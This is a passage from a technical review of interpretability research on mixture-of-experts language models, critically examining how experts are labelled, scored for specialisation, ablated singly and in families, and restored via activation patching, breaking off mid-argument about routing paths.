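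A wrong label can also score well. Expert 60 in layer 9 scored 0.88 with the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African". When Herbst and colleagues looked more closely, they found that it responds to fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa" and promotes similar-looking fragments. One of its strongest snippets is about GuruFocus.com, a financial website. They concluded that the expert detects spelling patterns, not culture or geography. The label scored well because these spellings are common in the names it describes.

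### Measuring specialisation without labels

The labels depend on how a language model words them, so Herbst and colleagues also devised a numerical measure. They grouped the tokens in OLMoE's vocabulary by the similarity of their columns in the unembedding matrix, using 10, 50, 100, 1,000 and 5,000 clusters. For example, one of the 5,000 clusters contains "bee", "bees" and "honey", and one of the 50 contains three-digit numbers.

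For each expert $i$, let $P_i(c)$ be the share of its tokens that belong to cluster $c$. The input score counts the tokens that the router sends to the expert, and the output score counts the tokens that the expert promotes according to the logit lens. Let $Q(c)$ be the average of these shares over all experts in the layer, and let $M = \tfrac12(P_i + Q)$. The specialisation score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

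$$S_i = \frac12\sum_c P_i(c)\log_2\frac{P_i(c)}{M(c)} \;+\; \frac12\sum_c Q(c)\log_2\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

The score is 0 if the expert's tokens match the layer average and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. Small samples differ from the average by chance, so each plotted value is the score minus what an expert would get by drawing the same number of tokens at random from the layer average.

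The bracket closer has these scores:

| Number of clusters | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.065 |
| Output score | 0.049 | 0.111 | 0.136 | 0.294 | 0.349 |

Herbst and colleagues infer that the expert receives all kinds of tokens but promotes only a few similar ones. Across OLMoE, output scores rise steeply in the late layers, where the scores with 5,000 clusters become much higher than those with 10. They conclude that late experts are "fine-grained task experts" that take in fairly general text and apply a precise operation to it, rather than specialists in broad subjects or processors of particular tokens.

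The low input scores support this less than they seem to, because the clusters group tokens without considering their context. The letter k counts the same in a formula as in a surname, so an expert could receive it only in formulas and still get a low input score. The output scores are more informative, since promoting `}}` is unusual in any context.

Scores for different numbers of clusters are also hard to compare, because merging two clusters can never increase the divergence. A finer division will therefore usually give a higher score whatever the expert does. It is more useful to look at how much of the score disappears when the clusters become coarser. If an expert promoted the vocabulary of a whole subject, and that subject formed one of the ten clusters, its score would be almost as high with 10 clusters as with 5,000. The bracket closer's score falls from 0.349 to 0.049, so its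 specialisation is clearly finer than the ten clusters. But it's not obvious that the ten clusters correspond to subjects. The one Herbst and colleagues describe consists of word stems and verbs, including "synth", "correl" and "walked".

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) raises the related objection that the score, when computed for only a few preset numbers of clusters, can identify the best of those resolutions but not the model's own.

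A more serious limitation for the claim of coherence is that the score does not depend on whether an expert's favoured clusters are related. If one OLMoE expert promoted only closing brackets, and no other expert in its layer did, it would score about 0.94, slightly below 1 because the layer average includes the expert itself. If another expert split its promotions evenly between words about bees and words about computer graphics, and no other expert promoted either, it would get the same score. Both would count as highly specialised, but only the first would have a single function. With 10 clusters, the second might score low, just like the first. The pattern that Herbst and colleagues attribute to fine-grained tasks therefore fits equally well with experts that each combine several unrelated narrow topics.

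By the same arithmetic, an expert would get the bracket closer's score of 0.349 if about 58% of the tokens it promoted lay in clusters that no other expert used and the other 42% followed the layer average. Other mixtures would give the same score, but all of them allow for a good deal of ordinary output.

Part of the rise towards the last layers may be an artifact of the logit lens. Herbst and colleagues note that the lens is noisy in early layers, where the vectors do not yet line up with the vocabulary. An early expert with one precise job could therefore seem to promote tokens almost at random.

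The case studies also fit "fine-grained" better than "task". Some labels describe operations, such as closing brackets or continuing a phrase after "and". Others describe narrow subjects. Expert 59 in layer 14 of OLMoE promotes the vocabulary of role-playing games, and an expert in layer 44 of Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues themselves describe an expert for patents and legal documents as close to a domain expert.

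### Testing labels on new sentences

A label that describes an expert's inputs and outputs might still fail to predict what the expert does in a new sentence. Herbst and colleagues tested this with a trigger-target experiment on ten randomly chosen experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. They gave Gemini only an expert's label and had it write 20 short texts for that expert. Each text contained a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. They then checked the texts by hand.

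In one example, the text is "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the", and the target is "room". For the role-playing expert, one text is "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", and the target is "mana", the magical energy in role-playing games.

Herbst and colleagues ran the model on each text and ranked the layer's experts by their direct logit attribution to the target. The expert being tested ranked among the top eight in most of the matched texts. On control texts, which Gemini had written for other experts in the same layer, the router did not select the tested expert in 80% of cases. The researchers conclude that their approach "captures the true causal mechanics of the model".

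Both figures look different when compared with chance. OLMoE selects eight experts per token, and the next category in the results after ranks four to eight is "not routed", so the ranking apparently covers only the selected experts. If so, an expert is in the top eight whenever the router selects it, even if it lowers the target's score.

The control figure is no more impressive. If routing were perfectly balanced, an unrelated expert would go unselected for 87.5% of tokens. The reported figure is 80%, so the router selected experts for unrelated texts somewhat more often than balanced routing would. This may be because, when a long trigger word consisted of several tokens, the researchers used the token with the highest routing weight, which gives an expert more than one chance of selection. With two tokens, an unrelated expert would have about a 23% chance if the router treated the tokens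 independently.

The matched texts still show that the labels predict routing on new text far better than chance, though not perfectly. The router selected the expert in more than half of them, compared with 20% of the control texts and the 12.5% expected under balanced routing. Gemini wrote these texts from the label alone, so they do not come from the expert's strongest snippets, and the researchers chose the experts at random, not for the quality of their labels. However, a text written to illustrate a label is likely to be a clearer example than most real text.

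Showing that the expert also writes what its label predicts would require comparing it with the other seven experts that ran. By chance, a selected expert would rank first in one case out of eight, and a random expert in one out of 64. Herbst and colleagues plot how often the expert came first but do not state the percentage or compare it with chance. If the expert came first in much more than one in eight of the texts on which it ran, the labels give some information about outputs as well as routing.

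Even then, the ranking could not show whether the model needed the expert to predict "mana". Attribution is particularly weak evidence in a layer as early as layer 4.

### Why the strongest activations look cleaner

All the labels are based on a tiny fraction of the tokens the experts process. If the router balances its load, an OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, and the peaks of its 40 best snippets are 0.016% of those 250,000. The positive test snippets come from the same 40, so testing on unseen snippets does not broaden the sample.

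A rare subject can therefore easily dominate a label. Just 40 snippets about role-playing games, out of 62,500, would be enough to supply all the evidence for the role-playing expert's label. Herbst and colleagues call it remarkable that OLMoE dedicates a whole expert to this subject. But they also report that the router sends this expert mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into", and role-playing games must make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text. The expert's high output score, 0.417 with 5,000 clusters, indicates unusual output over a larger sample, but we can't tell from the score which words are responsible.

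In other components, the examples with the strongest activations tend to be the easiest to describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features from sparse autoencoders trained on a small dense model. People saw five snippets, four of which activated the same feature, and had to pick the one that did not. They succeeded 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time with the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for weaker activations but still well above chance. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that methods for describing neurons in image models produce overly specific descriptions when they use only the highest activations, because they miss what the lower ones respond to.

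The examples that score highest on a direction can suggest a pattern even when the model has no meaningful unit there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an older language model. Annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest along each of 25 coordinates of the model's final layer and found a pattern in 80% of the sets. They also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions, but in only 14% of random collections of sentences. Sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble each other because the model places similar sentences close together. One coordinate also received three confident but incompatible descriptions, depending on which collection of text the sentences came from. An expert is not a random direction, but the experiment shows why labels for experts need to be compared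 with labels for units that nobody expects to be coherent.

Herbst and colleagues' choice is reasonable because an expert has little effect on tokens where it barely changes the residual stream, so its strongest outputs should be the best evidence of its function. Whether this holds depends on how small the other outputs are. Suppose an expert writes ten times as strongly on LaTeX as on anything else, and LaTeX makes up 2% of its tokens. The 40 snippets with the strongest outputs would all be LaTeX, and the label "LaTeX" would score perfectly. But the LaTeX outputs would account for only 17% of the total length of the vectors the expert writes.

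An example in the prompt that Herbst and colleagues publish suggests that the other outputs may not be negligible. In a snippet about online quizzes, the expert's strongest token scores 4.30, and the next four score 2.39, 2.01, 1.93 and 1.41. The fifth output is about a third as large as the largest, though its token is only a comma. This is weak evidence, because it is one snippet and all the tokens come from text on the same subject, but it would be easy to plot the full range of output sizes for every expert.

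The choice of examples also helps explain why these scores differ from the averages of 0.31 and 0.38 that Lasy and colleagues found for the same kind of label when they compared it with RouterInterp. They tested the labels on all kinds of text that the router sent to an expert, and only 15% of their passages were positive, which is one reason they caution against comparing the two sets of scores directly. A label that correctly accepts 80% of positive passages and wrongly accepts 20% of negative ones has an F1 score of 0.80 when half the passages are positive, but 0.55 when 15% are. The balance of the test set therefore explains much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

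The rest could come from several differences. Lasy and colleagues used other language models to write and test the labels, and their scorer required a closer match. Their positive passages also included tokens on which the expert may have written very little. They found that 19% of the OLMoE labels scored exactly zero because they were too narrow. Herbst and colleagues found the same fault in their own failures, and it should become more common as the test moves away from the strongest snippets.

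The two tests also measure different things. Lasy and colleagues examine when the router selects an expert, while Herbst and colleagues examine what the expert does when it writes most strongly. On gpt-oss-20b, labels based on the passages with the highest router scores did slightly better in the routing test (0.42) than labels based on the largest outputs (0.38). An expert could have one main function that its label describes correctly, yet receive many tokens unrelated to that function. It could also have several functions of similar importance, with a label that describes only the one producing the largest outputs. Either would produce high scores on the strongest snippets and low scores on the full range.

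Sampling across the range would help to separate them. *DECODE* (2026), a study of automatic explanations, divides a sparse autoencoder feature's activations into four levels of strength and takes five examples from each. An analyst could do the same with an expert's outputs, test the label at each level, and weight each result by how much the expert writes at that level. If the bracket closer's label held for most of its total output, the expert would have one main job, even if most of the tokens routed to it had nothing to do with LaTeX.

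## Removing experts, singly and in groups

Herbst and colleagues labelled experts but did not remove any. Other researchers have removed experts from several models, including OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two of the models whose experts Herbst and colleagues labelled. Removing a single expert usually has very little effect on the average prediction. Removing a larger group has more effect but tends to harm several abilities at once.

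### Predicting which experts matter

Engmann and colleagues asked whether statistics from ordinary runs can identify the experts a model needs. They studied five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average routing weight when selected, the average size of its activations, and how much those activations vary. This gave 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic.

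For each combination, they took 200 token positions from Wikipedia articles and ranked the experts running at each position by the statistic. They set the top-ranked expert's output to zero and recorded the rise in loss, then did the same with the bottom-ranked expert. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats. If the statistic were a good guide, removing the top-ranked expert would usually cost more. Engmann and colleagues summarised the difference as

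$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta L_{\text{top}} - \Delta L_{\text{bottom}})}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta L_{\text{top}} - \Delta L_{\text{bottom}})}$$

Every value of $d$ was below 0.23. If the differences followed a bell curve, a value of 0.23 would mean the top-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions, compared with 50% for a statistic with no predictive value. No combination met the researchers' standard of a significant t-test after correction for multiple tests, confirmed by a second, rank-based test.

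As a control, they ranked experts by the routing weight each received on the token being tested. In the last layer of OLMoE this gave a $d$ of 0.231, which they accept as a real effect and as proof that 200 positions are enough to find one. The contrast with the 60 effects is weaker than it looks, because the largest of them, for the variation of activations in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, was 0.222. Engmann and colleagues discount that effect because its p-value on the rank-based test was 0.036, above the corrected threshold of 0.0025. But the OLMoE control also missed its corrected threshold on that test, with a p-value of 0.019 against 0.01, and both results would pass without the correction.

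The 60 results also contain a weak pattern in the average size of activations, where 14 of the 15 effects were positive, with a mean of about 0.065. An effect that small would be nearly impossible to establish at any single layer, where the margin of error was about 0.14. The audit therefore rules out strong predictors more firmly than weak ones.

These results provide little evidence about whether experts have specific functions. Suppose an expert closes brackets, and brackets make up 1% of the tokens it processes. Removing it might raise the loss by 0.5 nats on those tokens and leave the rest unchanged, for an average increase of 0.005 nats. A sample of 200 positions where the expert ran would include about two where removing it mattered, and an average over a whole body of text could not identify them.

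### Losing most of a layer

Engmann and colleagues also removed experts from OLMoE cumulatively. They worked on one layer at a time, zeroing its eight active experts in order of routing weight, highest first, until one remained. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats, over 500 positions.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
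| 1 of 8 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

Removing seven experts from any of the tested layers between 0 and 9 increased the loss by at most 0.083 nats, which corresponds to the correct token becoming about 8% less likely. Removing seven from layer 15, the last layer, increased the loss by 0.431 nats, which corresponds to the correct token becoming about 35% less likely. The researchers did not test layers 10 to 14.

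Removing seven experts barely affected most positions, even in layer 15. The median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats at every layer. But at the worst-affected 5% of positions in layer 15, loss rose by at least 2.63 nats, and a rise of 2.63 nats makes the correct token about 14 times less likely. Experts with narrow functions would produce this pattern, since each would matter greatly for a few tokens and hardly at all for the rest. So would a general-purpose layer that the model needed only for difficult predictions. Telling these apart would require checking whether the tokens badly affected by removing a given expert have anything in common. Engmann and colleagues report how much the loss rose, but not which tokens were affected.

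They attribute the small losses in earlier layers to redundancy, but the experts in a layer need not duplicate one another. With seven experts removed, only the one with the smallest routing weight is left, and it is unlikely to make up for the other seven. Instead, the model is working without most of the layer's output at that position. The residual stream still carries what earlier layers wrote, and later layers can adjust. The layer also ran normally on all the preceding tokens, and later attention layers can retrieve information from them. A dense layer might be just as dispensable at a single position, but the experiment did not include a dense model.

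So in most of OLMoE's layers, an expert could have consistent inputs and outputs without the typical prediction depending on it. Experts that predictions do depend on are more likely to be in layer 15, which contains the bracket closer that Herbst and colleagues describe. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) removed single experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B had selected on prompts about religion or clock times. They found no reliable selective harm, which is similar to the results for OLMoE's earlier layers.

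One comparison suggests that MoE models tolerate the loss of neurons better than dense ones. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMoE and the dense OLMo-7B on relations such as a country and its capital, counting an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Removing the most important 1% of feed-forward neurons lowered the score by about 35% in OLMoE and 96% in OLMo-7B. The paper concludes that sparse routing spreads knowledge more widely. If so, it would be harder to find a single expert responsible for a piece of knowledge.

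However, there is a similar gap for attention heads, which neither model divides into experts. Removing the ten most important heads lowered performance by less than 10% in OLMoE and about 50% in OLMo-7B, even though ten heads are 4% of OLMoE's total and 1% of OLMo-7B's. Routing might indirectly make attention more robust. The two models also differ in depth, training data and length of training, any of which could explain part of both gaps.

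### Three experts that the whole model needs

Removing a few particular experts can make a model perform much worse. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found three such experts among the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Removing them lowered the model's average score on nine benchmarks from 70.2 to 55.0, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 89.6% to 42.4%. Removing randomly chosen experts instead left the average at 70.4. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained to reason step by step, removing ten of 15,677 experts lowered the average on five reasoning and coding benchmarks from 75.6 to 1.8.

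Su and colleagues traced the damage to extremely large values that these experts write to the residual stream at certain tokens. Later attention layers use these tokens as "attention sinks", places to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Removing the experts made the large values disappear and the attention sinks collapse.

Removing these experts lowered Qwen3's scores on all nine benchmarks, so the harm is not selective. Yet the experts have an unusually clear function, which is to create the large values that attention sinks depend on. An expert can therefore have one well-defined function and still fail a selectivity test if many abilities depend on that function.

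### Repeated training data and the cost of removal

How dispensable an expert is also depends on how the model was trained. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained small MoE models on a fixed total amount of text and varied how much of it was repeated. Models that used about 80 million parameters per token trained on 1.6 billion tokens. Some runs repeated no text, while others made 32 passes over the same 50 million tokens.

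After training, the researchers zeroed each expert in turn without changing the routing or the other experts' weights. They measured the rise in loss on 16,384 tokens of web text and took the median over all experts and layers. Repeating the training data 32 times multiplied this median by 1.1 in models with 16 experts per layer and by 2.3 in models with 128. Both kinds of model used four experts per token.

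Jha and colleagues measured the effect of removing experts against the intact model and did not report a separate baseline of random experts. Such a baseline would add little here, because the median over every expert already gives the effect of removing a typical one. But the experiment lacks a breakdown by kind of text. Jha and colleagues interpret a larger drop in performance as a sign of greater specialisation, but removing an expert that helped equally with every token would also cause a large drop.

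The models trained on repeated data were also much worse at predicting new text. With 64 experts, the loss on held-out web text rose from 4.61 to 6.05 nats. Removing experts may therefore have done more damage in these models because the experts had memorised parts of the training data, not because they had developed more distinct roles. Dropout, which randomly zeroes parts of each layer's output during training, reduced the damage. So the redundancy in OLMoE is not a fixed property of MoE models, and some designs even train experts to be removable.

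### Removing the experts behind one fact

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) looks for experts that help a model recall particular facts. The method relies on the fact that a model may answer a question correctly in some languages but not in others. For example, it might correctly name the species associated with the first stone tools in English but not in Romanian. Experts that receive more routing weight when the model answers correctly are candidates for helping it recall the fact.

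They asked each question in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset, and recorded every expert's average routing weight. They subtracted each expert's usual weight for that language, then tested whether the remainder was higher in the languages where the model answered correctly. To avoid experts with general roles, they left out the first and last few layers and any expert that ranked among the most heavily weighted for more than 5% of a dataset's questions. They kept at most 25 experts per question.

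They then removed all the experts they had identified for a question at once, lowering those experts' router scores so that others replaced them, and asked the question again. As baselines, they separately tried removing the same number of random experts and removing the experts they had identified for a different question.

| | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for which the method identified experts | 381 | 325 |
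| Average number of experts removed | 20.4 | 16.7 |
| Correct answers lost, question's own experts removed | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Correct answers lost, another question's experts removed | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Correct answers lost, random experts removed | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Questions lost in every language | 69 (18%) | 38 (12%) |

Removing another question's experts is the more informative baseline, because it tests whether the experts matter for one fact or for factual questions in general. It did only slightly more damage than removing random experts. This is some of the best evidence that removing a small part of an MoE model can have a narrow effect.

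Neither baseline fully controls for how active the experts were. The experts identified for a question had more weight than usual on that question, whereas random experts and those from other questions may hardly have run on it. A stricter comparison would remove experts that were just as active on the question but whose weights did not differ between right and wrong answers. The count of 69 questions lost in every language has no random baseline of its own, which makes it hard to interpret, because a question that the model originally answered correctly in one language is much easier to lose completely than one it answered correctly in twenty.

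Removal was also markedly less effective for facts that the model recalled reliably, meaning those it had answered correctly in more than 80% of the languages. Removing the experts corrected about 4% of the answers that GLM-4.5-Air had originally gotten wrong, and random removal corrected about as many. Bandarkar and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reached the answer through other experts, which would mean their success rate understates the importance of the experts they removed.

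The results support the claim that removing a set of experts can have a narrow effect, but not that removing a single expert does. Bandarkar and colleagues report that most of the experts identified for a question were unique to it. But for GLM-4.5-Air, the 381 questions required about 7,800 selections from at most 4,480 eligible experts, so some experts must have been selected repeatedly. The model also stores far more than 381 facts. A set of 20 experts can be specific to one fact even if each expert in it is also used for hundreds of other facts, just as a phone number can be unique although every digit in it is common.

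### Families of experts in Command A+

Salomone and colleagues tested much broader groups in Command A+, an open 218-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Each layer has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, eight of which run for each token. They ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much routing weight each expert received. For each of six subjects (Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning), they chose the 16 experts whose use rose most on that subject. They fixed these six groups and their expected roles before removing any experts.

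They removed a family by masking it in the router, so other experts took its place and the weights of the selected experts still added up to one. A family counted as a module if it passed two tests. The harm to its own subject had to exceed the mean harm from removing random groups of 16 experts by more than two standard deviations, and the harm to any other subject could be at most a third as large as the harm to its own.

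The researchers applied these tests in two ways. The simple rule used the measured effects as they stood. The strict rule allowed for sampling error by using 95% confidence intervals. To be selective under the strict rule, a family had to satisfy

$$\text{upper bound of harm to the worst-affected other subject} \;<\; \tfrac{1}{3} \times \text{lower bound of harm to its own subject}$$

They measured harm in four ways: accuracy on tasks, loss on the text of problems, loss on correct solutions, and loss on ordinary text in each language. The table gives the results they rely on most, with harm measured in nats. The language results come from Wikipedia articles, which they had not used in an earlier round of tests.

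| Family | Harm to own subject (95% interval) | Threshold from random groups | Largest harm to another subject | Second as share of first | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | 24% | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | 33% | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | 59% | Fail | Fail |
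| Mathematics | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | 22% | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | 35% | Fail | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | – | – | Fail | Fail |

Removing the Arabic family raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. The lower bound of this effect is 1.73 nats, which allows up to a third as much harm, 0.58 nats, to another language. The largest measured harm was 0.43 nats. For the Spanish family, a third of the lower bound is only 0.41 nats, slightly less than the 0.43 nats of harm that its removal did to Arabic.

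The mathematics family, by contrast, fails the strict rule because the evidence for its selectivity is uncertain, not because removing it does broad harm. Its largest side effect, as a share of the harm to mathematics itself, was slightly smaller than the Arabic family's. But its effects were small and the samples contained only 80 to 150 items, so the researchers could not rule out a side effect larger than a third of that harm.

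### How the verdict changes with the measurement

The apparent modularity of Spanish, mathematics and code varied with the test. Removing the Spanish family of experts had a clearly selective effect on FLORES-200, a collection of short translated passages, but on the Wikipedia articles it also harmed Arabic. The Spanish and Arabic families share only 2 of their 16 experts, and the researchers did not determine whether those two caused the harm to Arabic.

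The mathematics family satisfied the simple rule when the researchers measured the loss on correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems itself, removing the family lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points in mathematics, but also by 11 points on a general exam. Salomone and colleagues suggest that both tasks use the same reasoning, which the model needs to produce an answer but not to recognise one. These figures are imprecise, since the mathematics test had only 25 problems and a 16-point drop is four of them.

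For code, removing the family had no measurable effect on accuracy in 60 programming problems, but it raised the loss on the text of such problems by 1.29 nats and on the text of mathematics problems by 0.62. The experts clearly help the model process code, but 60 problems are too few to detect a small effect on accuracy, so it remains unclear whether the model needs them to write code.

The researchers conclude that Arabic is separable because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, whereas mathematics and code share computations with other subjects. This explanation is plausible, but it cannot be tested within the study because only one family passed the strict rule.

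The one-third rule also treats general damage as a lack of selectivity, although removing any 16 experts does some harm. Removing the Spanish family did 0.43 nats of harm on Arabic text, below the threshold of 0.64 set by removing random groups. Removing the mathematics family did 0.08 nats of harm to general reasoning, also below the threshold of 0.19. Neither result shows that the family has a special role in the other subject. The code family's effect on mathematics, however, was 0.17 nats, which slightly exceeds the threshold of 0.15. The rule is useful for judging whether someone could remove a family without doing much other damage, but it is less suited to establishing what the family does.

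### The positive control and the study's limits

To check that their method could find modules, Salomone and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-30B-A3B, where earlier work had found separate experts for languages and tasks. In Qwen3, two languages shared on average 60% of their combined experts, but a language and a task shared only 19%. In Command A+ the figures were 49% and 40%, so its language and task experts are much less distinct.

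These Qwen3 figures describe routing, and the study reports no results from removing the Qwen3 families. The control shows that the method can detect separate routing patterns, but not that a real module would pass the removal test. The study also lacked a negative control, meaning a model known to have no modules.

The earlier work on Qwen3, *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), also covers gpt-oss-20b. In the latter model, none of the 9 experts specialised in mathematics were among the 63 specialised in multilingual text. This is only weak evidence that the two groups are distinct, because random sets of those sizes from the model's 768 experts would have no overlap about 46% of the time.

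The way Salomone and colleagues defined the families may also have made modules harder to find. They identify the two experts shared by Spanish and Arabic as numbers 30 and 86, without giving a layer, and they mask each family at every layer. A family therefore appears to be a set of 16 numbers removed from all 32 layers, or about 512 experts in total. Expert numbers are arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next. If this reading is right, each family contains many experts with no special link to its subject. Choosing 16 experts separately for each layer could give cleaner results.

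The study has other limits. It compares languages only with languages and abilities only with abilities, so the Arabic family passed without a test of whether removing it harms mathematics or code. The random threshold comes from about ten groups. The main results come from a compressed version of the model, but in a repeat of the test on the uncompressed version, again only Arabic passed the strict rule. The harm to Arabic was almost identical, at 1.81 nats, while Spanish went from just passing the simple rule to just failing it.

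Salomone and colleagues masked experts that the router uses for every subject. As they masked up to 32 of the most widely shared ones, accuracy on the general exam fell gradually, by about 11 points in all. This suggests that an expert may receive tokens from every subject without being needed for all of them.

### Broad families and narrow jobs

The failure of five of the six expert families in Command A+ does not refute Herbst and colleagues' claim about single experts. That claim concerns fine-grained tasks, not broad subjects, as Salomone and colleagues acknowledge. A family of experts for mathematics would combine many such tasks, and some of them, such as closing brackets, are useful in other subjects too. If experts have narrow jobs that several subjects share, broad families should fail a selectivity test even if every expert in them is perfectly coherent.

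However, the reply is not evidence that single experts are coherent, because families would fail in the same way if each expert did a mixture of unrelated things. The Arabic result is not conclusive either. A group can be selective for a language even if its members have different functions within that language, or functions in other languages that their replacements can take over.

A subject may instead depend on parts of the model that do not coincide with experts. Zhou and colleagues removed neurons rather than whole experts. For each kind of text, they zeroed the 10% of neurons in each layer that contributed most, wherever in the layer they were. Removing the neurons for code reduced accuracy on two sets of programming problems to 0.4% or less in all six models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, accuracy on one set fell from 87.2% to zero. Removing a random 10% of neurons never lowered a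 score on any of their nine tests by more than 16 points.

By comparison, Salomone and colleagues masked 12.5% of the routed experts in Command A+ and found no loss of programming accuracy. The contrast suggests that choosing individual neurons may find more of what a task depends on than choosing whole experts. However, the models differ, and masking allows other experts to replace the masked ones, which zeroing neurons does not.

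Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the neurons they had removed. A model that could no longer write coherent text would also score zero on programming, so the code result does not show selectivity. Their results for Chinese weakly suggest it. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the neurons that contributed most to Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered the score on a Chinese exam from 84% to 37%. Removing those that contributed most to ordinary Chinese text lowered it only to 77%. Which neurons are important therefore depends on the format of the task as well as the language.

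None of these experiments tests a single expert on the narrow task that its label describes. OLMoE's bracket closer would be a good candidate because it is in the last layer, so no later layer could compensate for its removal. If removing it had little effect on LaTeX brackets, that would be strong evidence against its label.

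## Restoring and forcing experts, singly and along paths

Researchers have also tested whether experts' outputs are enough to produce a behaviour, by restoring those outputs in damaged runs and by forcing experts to run. They have done this with single experts and with expert paths, the sequences of experts that tokens pass through across layers.

### Restoring factual answers in two models

Lu and colleagues added noise to the subjects of factual prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and then restored one component's output at the last token. They measured how much this recovered the correct answer's lead, which in this example is the score of "Virginia" minus the score of a chosen wrong answer, "Milan".

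For each model, they used 256 prompts on which the correct answer originally led by at least 1.0 and the noise reduced the lead by at least 0.5. They used half of the prompts to choose a layer and then the expert within it that restored the most on average, considering only experts that ran on at least half of these prompts. They measured the chosen expert's effect on the other half, so luck in choosing it could not inflate the result.

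| Held-out prompts | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, layer 44, expert 69 | Mixtral-8x7B, layer 19, expert 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the expert ran | 116 of 128 | 83 of 128 |
| Lead regained by restoring the whole layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Lead regained by restoring the expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Lead regained by restoring another expert that ran | 0.06 | 0.27 |

In Qwen3, expert 69 accounted for 51% of the layer's effect. The seven other experts that ran on each prompt would account for most of the rest at 0.06 each. Expert 69 was the most effective of the eight on 53 of the 115 prompts that allowed a ranking. It regained 0.46 more of the lead than the running expert whose routing weight was closest to its own, so routing weight does not explain its advantage. When the researchers scaled both experts' vectors to the same length, the difference fell to 0.19, so more than half of the advantage came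 from the vector's length and the rest from its direction.

The expert's output was specific to the fact. Adding the vector from a different fact's prompt changed the lead by −0.03 on average. But restoring the expert only partly repaired the model's answer. The probability of the correct answer rose on 67% of the prompts, but the correct answer did not become the model's first choice on any of them.

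Expert 69 runs at the end of nearly all these prompts, although an average expert in Qwen3 runs on only one token in sixteen. But its effect was concentrated on questions about places. Restoring it regained more than 1.0 of the lead for questions about countries, administrative regions, headquarters and places of work, but less than 0.05 for genres and playing positions. Each figure comes from only five to seven prompts. If the pattern holds up, part of the expert's function could reasonably be described as naming the place that answers the question. However, layer 44 is close to the end of the model, so the expert may be passing on an answer that earlier layers computed.

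In Mixtral, restoring expert 6 regained less of the lead than restoring the other experts that ran, partly because expert 6 did not run on 45 of the prompts. On the 83 prompts where it did run, it regained 0.08 less than the other selected expert. Lu and colleagues then restored both experts that the router had selected on the intact prompt, which regained 0.30 more than restoring other pairs from the layer. Most of those other pairs included an expert that ran on neither version of the prompt, and restoring such an expert does nothing. On the 70 prompts where the noise had changed the router's selection, they could compare the selected pair with pairs whose experts had each run on at least one version, and its advantage was 0.18.

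Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect in Mixtral comes from the selected set of experts, not from any one of them. But the set changes from prompt to prompt and its members' contributions simply add up, so the result doesn't show that two experts perform a joint function. It also doesn't rule out narrow specialists, because the search only considered experts that ran on at least half of all the prompts. Expert 6 did better than the alternative on questions about native languages and occupations, though there were only 12 and 7 of these. A separate search for each type of fact might find single experts that the general search missed.

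### What the router can and cannot read

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that experts respond to unrelated things and argue that the natural unit is the path rather than the single expert. Herbst and colleagues, by contrast, call the expert level "a valid and effective unit of analysis".

The argument for paths begins with the router's linearity. Because its scores are $s = Px$, it can respond only to directions that the rows of $P$ span. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same directions, which one can obtain from the singular value decomposition of $P$. The token vector then splits into two perpendicular parts:

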